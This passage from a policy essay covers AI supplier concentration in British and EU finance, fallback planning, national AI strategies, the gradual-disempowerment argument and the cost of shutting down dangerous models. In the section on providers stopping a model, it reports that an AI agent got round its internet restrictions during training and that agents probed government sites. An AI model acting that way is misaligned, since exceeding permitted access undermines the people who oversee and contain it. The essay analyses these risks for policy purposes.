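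Frigerio and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from how long people keep the same way of working and how quickly an unused skill halves. This works if people relearn as fast as they forget, which is an assumption of their model. If the speeds differ, Lambiotte's result means the threshold of return depends on relearning, so a study that measured only forgetting could badly misestimate the threshold. The insurer could collect some of the missing evidence by recording how many weeks of practice its readers need to pass again after failing a quarterly test.

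## Reversibility for whole sectors and countries

The insurer's exit plan assumes that its second provider, provider B, can take on 2,000 more claims a day. It probably can if the insurer is the only customer leaving provider A. But if provider A withdraws its model, all its other customers will need a replacement at the same time.

Suppose ten insurers of the same size use provider A and have all chosen provider B as their fallback. Provider B has spare capacity for 6,000 claims a day. Each insurer tests its switch separately, adding 2,000 claims a day to provider B's load, and the test succeeds. When provider A's service is withdrawn, all ten are ready to switch after five working days, with 6,000 claims waiting at each. But provider B can take only 600 claims a day from each insurer. Each insurer's own readers decide another 800, so its queue keeps growing by 600 a day and exceeds the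 limit of 10,000 on the twelfth working day. Contractors may not be able to help, because each insurer would want 55 and the country may not have 550 people who can do the work at short notice.

The size of the largest provider matters as much as the number of providers. If a provider with a share *s* of a sector's AI work disappears, the others have to raise their output by *s* / (1 − *s*) to replace it. If the provider did 10 per cent of the work, the increase is 11 per cent, which the others might manage within days. If it did 40 per cent, the increase is 67 per cent, and somebody would have to pay for spare machines that stand idle in ordinary years.

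### Why no firm wants to pay alone

The insurer's £45,000 standby contract with provider B would save it £1.5 million if its model were withdrawn. At a 5 per cent yearly risk of withdrawal, the contract is worth £75,000 a year. Suppose £1.2 million of the £1.5 million comes from keeping customers who would otherwise leave for a rival. If the rivals have lost the same model and have no fallback, those customers have no better insurer to switch to. The contract then saves only £300,000 and is worth £15,000 a year, a third of its cost.

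The insurer should therefore buy the contract if its rivals do and drop it if they don't. A sector can settle into a state where every firm buys or one where none does, and although the second is worse, no single firm has a reason to leave it. An insurer that prepared alone might win customers after its rivals failed, but the new business would have to be worth £600,000 to make the contract worthwhile.

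Until then, the insurer has higher costs than its rivals. The standby contract adds only 9p a claim, but keeping 40 readers costs £1.2 million a year at the contractors' price, or £2.40 a claim. A rival that dismissed most of its readers could cut its prices with the saving. A rule that required every insurer to have a fallback would remove this disadvantage, and once they all had one, each would have its own reason to keep it. The rule would also have to stop them from all relying on provider B.

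British financial firms already share a small number of suppliers. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three companies accounted for 54 per cent of firms' reported relationships with model providers, and three accounted for 79 per cent of those with cloud and computing providers (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*). Firms considered many of their cloud relationships critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans.

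These figures describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms, and that the mix of firms has changed since 2024. The figures also count relationships, so they don't show what share of the work would have to move to another provider if one failed.

Firms can easily end up with the same second supplier. In an international survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57 per cent used Google's. Those shares add up to 133 per cent, so at least 33 per cent of the firms used both. Each of these firms looks diversified on its own, but many of them would turn to Google at once if OpenAI's models disappeared.

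### What supervisors can do

No firm can fully see what the rest of its sector relies on, as Shelby points out, but supervisors can learn a lot from the contract registers that DORA requires. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to choose which providers to oversee directly, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

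DORA sets four criteria for the choice: how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far they rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it is to replace. For the last criterion, the authorities consider whether real alternatives exist and how difficult it would be to move data and work to them, so a provider with many competitors can still count as hard to replace.

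The authorities published their first list of 19 critical providers on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud companies, data centres, network and infrastructure companies, and suppliers of technology made for finance. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them.

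Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025 but apply only to providers that the Treasury designates. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Designated providers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Regulators can also make rules for a particular provider.

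None of the nine British designations is for developing AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Google and Microsoft are on it for their cloud businesses, and the regulators oversee only the services that the financial system relies on. Shelby, writing in July 2026, had expected the British regime to cover major AI providers. Neither account of the EU list mentions OpenAI or Anthropic.

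This leaves a gap for an insurer that reaches provider A's model through Amazon's cloud. Regulators can check whether Amazon would recover from a fire, but if provider A withdraws the model, Amazon won't be able to run it even on working machines. Fable 5's customers on Amazon's cloud were in this position in June. Regulators would learn more about provider A's recovery plans if it were designated, but designation wouldn't stop a foreign government from ordering a withdrawal or create a substitute for the model.

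Supervisors could learn more from the exit plans that firms already have to write. They could count how many plans list the same second provider, then ask that provider how much capacity it has reserved for those firms. A register of contracts would miss any fallback provider that a firm has named but has no contract with. Supervisors could also run an exercise in which every insurer has to leave provider A in the same week.

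UK regulators have begun some of this work. The Bank of England warns in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that the most capable AI models are deepening links across the financial system through shared technologies and providers. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reports that the Bank is considering AI scenarios for its resilience tests. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now expects firms to maintain fallbacks and to understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

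In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, named dependence on outside suppliers as a source of AI risk. The blogger elmerdata summarises its work in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), the Board has made AI one of its priorities for 2027.

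British MPs accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Its deputy governor rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The MPs' criticism has some merit with regard to model developers, although the Treasury holds the power to designate them as critical third parties.

### National strategies after June 2026

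The US order against Fable 5 showed other countries that their hospitals and companies could lose a model because of a dispute in Washington. A government that wants to prevent this can buy from several foreign suppliers, run open-weight models on machines inside the country, or build a full domestic supply of AI.

| Strategy | Extra cost | Capability lost | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
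| Several foreign suppliers | Contracts, tests and approvals for each | None in normal times | Foreign governments, clouds and chips |
| Open-weight models on domestic machines | Machines, electricity and specialist staff | The gap between these models and the best closed ones | Imported chips, and foreign developers for new versions |
| Full domestic supply | All of the above, plus training models and eventually making chips | Large, unless the country can match the leading developers | The domestic supplier, and imported equipment for making chips |

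The first strategy costs the least. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, similarly believes that British finance can be sovereign through control and choice without owning its technology. It is right that ownership isn't necessary, though its members would benefit from the policy. But a choice of three American suppliers gives little protection against an order from the American government. A country could add suppliers from elsewhere if it trusts them with its data.

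With the second strategy, nobody can recall a model that the country has already downloaded. If another government stops exporting chips, the machines the country already owns will keep working for years, which leaves time to find another solution. The country also doesn't need enough machines for all of its public services' AI work. If only a fifth of that work is urgent, it can size the domestic system for that fifth and let the rest wait or go back to manual work. But a system nobody uses in normal times may not work in an emergency, so some of the urgent work should run on it every day.

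A country that builds its own AI systems usually still depends on foreign suppliers for part of what it needs. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer in Switzerland, but that supercomputer used chips designed by the American company Nvidia. To remove that dependence, Switzerland would have to design and manufacture its own advanced chips, at enormous cost.

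A domestic supplier adds protection mainly because it fails for different reasons from the foreign ones. Suppose a foreign government has a 2 per cent chance each year of cutting off all its companies' models, and each company has a separate 3 per cent chance of failing. A new domestic supplier, with less money and experience, has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If failures last long enough to overlap, the yearly chance of having no model is:

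| Suppliers | Chance of having no model |
|---|---|
| Two from the same foreign country | 2.1% |
| One foreign and one domestic | 0.5% |
| Domestic only | 10% |

Replacing one of the two foreign suppliers with a domestic one cuts the risk by about three quarters. If the government then bans the remaining foreign supplier, the risk becomes 20 times higher. Diversification becomes isolation when a country starts removing working alternatives instead of adding them. This can happen without a ban, for example if every ministry must buy the domestic model and nobody maintains a connection to another.

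### When institutions stop needing people

A country with its own models and chips could still be unable to reduce its use of AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to whole societies without any AI system seizing power.

One argument starts with the reasons institutions serve people. Some are formal, such as elections and consumers' freedom to shop elsewhere. But companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can bargain, strike or refuse an order. If AI can do their work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to replace them, and institutions will lose one of their reasons to take people's interests into account.

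The formal protections could then weaken too. Companies that earn their money with few workers can spend it to influence elections, and a government that collects most of its taxes from such companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters. Culture may also change as AI produces more of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these effects reinforce one another, so that by the time most people want to reverse course, they no longer have the influence to do so.

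In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, an adviser's critical memo took three years to become public, so human participation was a weak protection there. But if the authority had replaced its advisers with AI, the memo might never have been written.

Countries that live off oil offer a rough parallel, because their governments need less tax from their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. So even in the best-studied case, it isn't clear that governments become less accountable when they need less from their people.

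Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to permanent disempowerment into three steps, in which people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way to regain it. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone doesn't lead to disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Fallbacks and practised skills therefore matter most at the last step, because they can help people regain influence even after delegating a great deal.

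In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give one of the strongest replies. They distinguish between inventing a capability, building useful products with it, and spreading those products through society. They argue that the last stage is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because safety rules and liability hold back risky uses. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors. Slow adoption gives institutions time to notice and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that people will increasingly specify and supervise what AI does, and so will remain in control even as their jobs change.

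The British survey supports part of this reply. Among the firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent were using or planning to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, carry out trades or start payments. But the share of important AI systems that came from outside suppliers rose by 18 percentage points in two years.

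Slow change only partly addresses Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which depends more on the direction of change than on its speed. The insurer's readers can lose their skills over several years while still approving every payment and remaining formally in charge. People can use the extra time to correct the process only if someone is measuring it and has the power to act.

Another objection is that societies already support many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners receive large sums from the state, and children receive years of schooling. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners vote, and that working people expect to grow old and care about their parents and children. Support for pensioners and children may therefore still depend on people whose work is needed. Nobody knows how much of that support would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed.

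A few people could also own or control the AI systems and become more powerful. Humanity as a whole wouldn't have lost control then, but most people would have, and they would find it just as hard to reverse course. The remedies would differ, since competition law and taxes can limit the owners' power but may do little about a process that no one directs.

Kulveit and colleagues have identified a plausible mechanism, but there is too little evidence to say how likely it is. Researchers could start with a smaller question, such as whether benefits offices that replace most of their staff with AI take longer than other offices to correct their mistakes when the public complains.

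### Who pays when a provider stops

A provider or a government may need to stop a model because it is dangerous, and this will be harder if hospitals and banks can't work without it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

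Both news agencies described it as a pause in training. If that is right, customers kept the models they were already using, and the immediate burden fell mostly on OpenAI, whose products were delayed. Customers waiting for the next model couldn't easily plan for its arrival, because OpenAI tied the end of the pause to its confidence in additional safeguards instead of a date.

The burden of a shutdown would fall differently if the dangerous model were already in wide use. UK Finance reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee counts frontier AI providers among the finance industry's common dependencies, and that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once.

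Suppose a provider discovers that a model used by 1,000 companies might help its users cause a disaster, and needs two weeks to fix the fault. Stopping the model would cost the provider £50 million. Without fallbacks, each customer would lose £2 million, so the total cost would be £2.05 billion. With fallbacks, each would lose £100,000, and the total would be £150 million. If the chance of a disaster in those two weeks is 1 per cent, stopping the model without fallbacks is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than £205 billion. With fallbacks, the threshold is £15 billion.

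Fallbacks therefore make it easier to stop a dangerous model in time. This benefits everyone the model would otherwise have harmed, but the deployers pay for the fallbacks, so they will probably buy too few. This is a stronger reason for governments to require or subsidise fallbacks than the losses from ordinary outages, which fall largely on the deployers and their customers.

Stopping Fable 5 after three days on sale caused relatively little disruption. If it had been in use for three years, a government with the same evidence might have hesitated for weeks before stopping it. Providers could reduce the disruption by releasing models in stages and keeping the previous version available, though that only helps if the older model doesn't have the same fault. If the danger comes from something all advanced models share, deployers would need to switch to simpler software or people.

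One objection is that governments can misuse the ability to stop AI systems with little disruption. A government that knows its allies have good fallbacks may be more willing to cut off their access over a trade dispute. But those allies would also have less to fear from the threat, so it would give the government less leverage.

### When no person can do the work

All of the insurer's fallbacks depend on people being able to read claims, but AI may do some tasks that no person can. Shelby cites a joint statement from May 2026 in which the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury warned that frontier models were already better at cyberattacks than a skilled human practitioner. A bank that uses AI to find and repair weaknesses in its software can't simply hand the work back to its staff, because attackers will still have AI.

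For some other tasks of this kind, an older method can partly replace the AI system. Suppose an AI system detects a heart condition in scans that look normal to every doctor, and saves 100 lives a year across a country. The older method, monitoring patients in hospital, saved 60 a year. If the AI system were unavailable for a month, about eight more people would die, or about three if hospitals had kept the older method ready.

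Even if they have closed the monitoring wards, they will save more lives than before unless the AI system is unavailable for more than 40 per cent of the year. Accepting this dependence would be reasonable if the money for the wards could save more lives elsewhere. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the bank, because if it loses its AI system, it faces attackers who have improved since it last relied on people, and it ends up worse off than before it adopted AI.

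Slower adoption would give the hospitals time to learn how often the system fails. Introducing it in only half the country for the first year would save about 20 fewer lives that year than introducing it everywhere, but the hospitals could compare the two halves and would keep staff who know the older method. That loss of life may be too great to justify delaying a system with good trial results, but the delay could be justified for a system that might harm patients in ways a short trial would miss. The bank has less room to wait, because attackers will keep targeting it in the meantime.

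Using several AI systems from different developers protects against the loss of any one of them. The systems may still make the same mistakes, and when they disagree, people may be unable to tell which is right. This matters less when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A bank's staff may be unable to find a security weakness that an AI system has found, but once it shows them how an attack would work, they can test whether the repair stops it. Doctors can't check a prediction about a patient's heart that way. They have to wait months or years to see who falls ill, and by then a second system with the same fault may have misjudged thousands of patients.

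The bank can also reduce what it needs AI to defend. It could disconnect old systems it no longer needs, and decide in advance which payments to suspend if its AI defences failed. People would then have fewer systems to protect, and could suspend those payments in an orderly way until the defences were working again.
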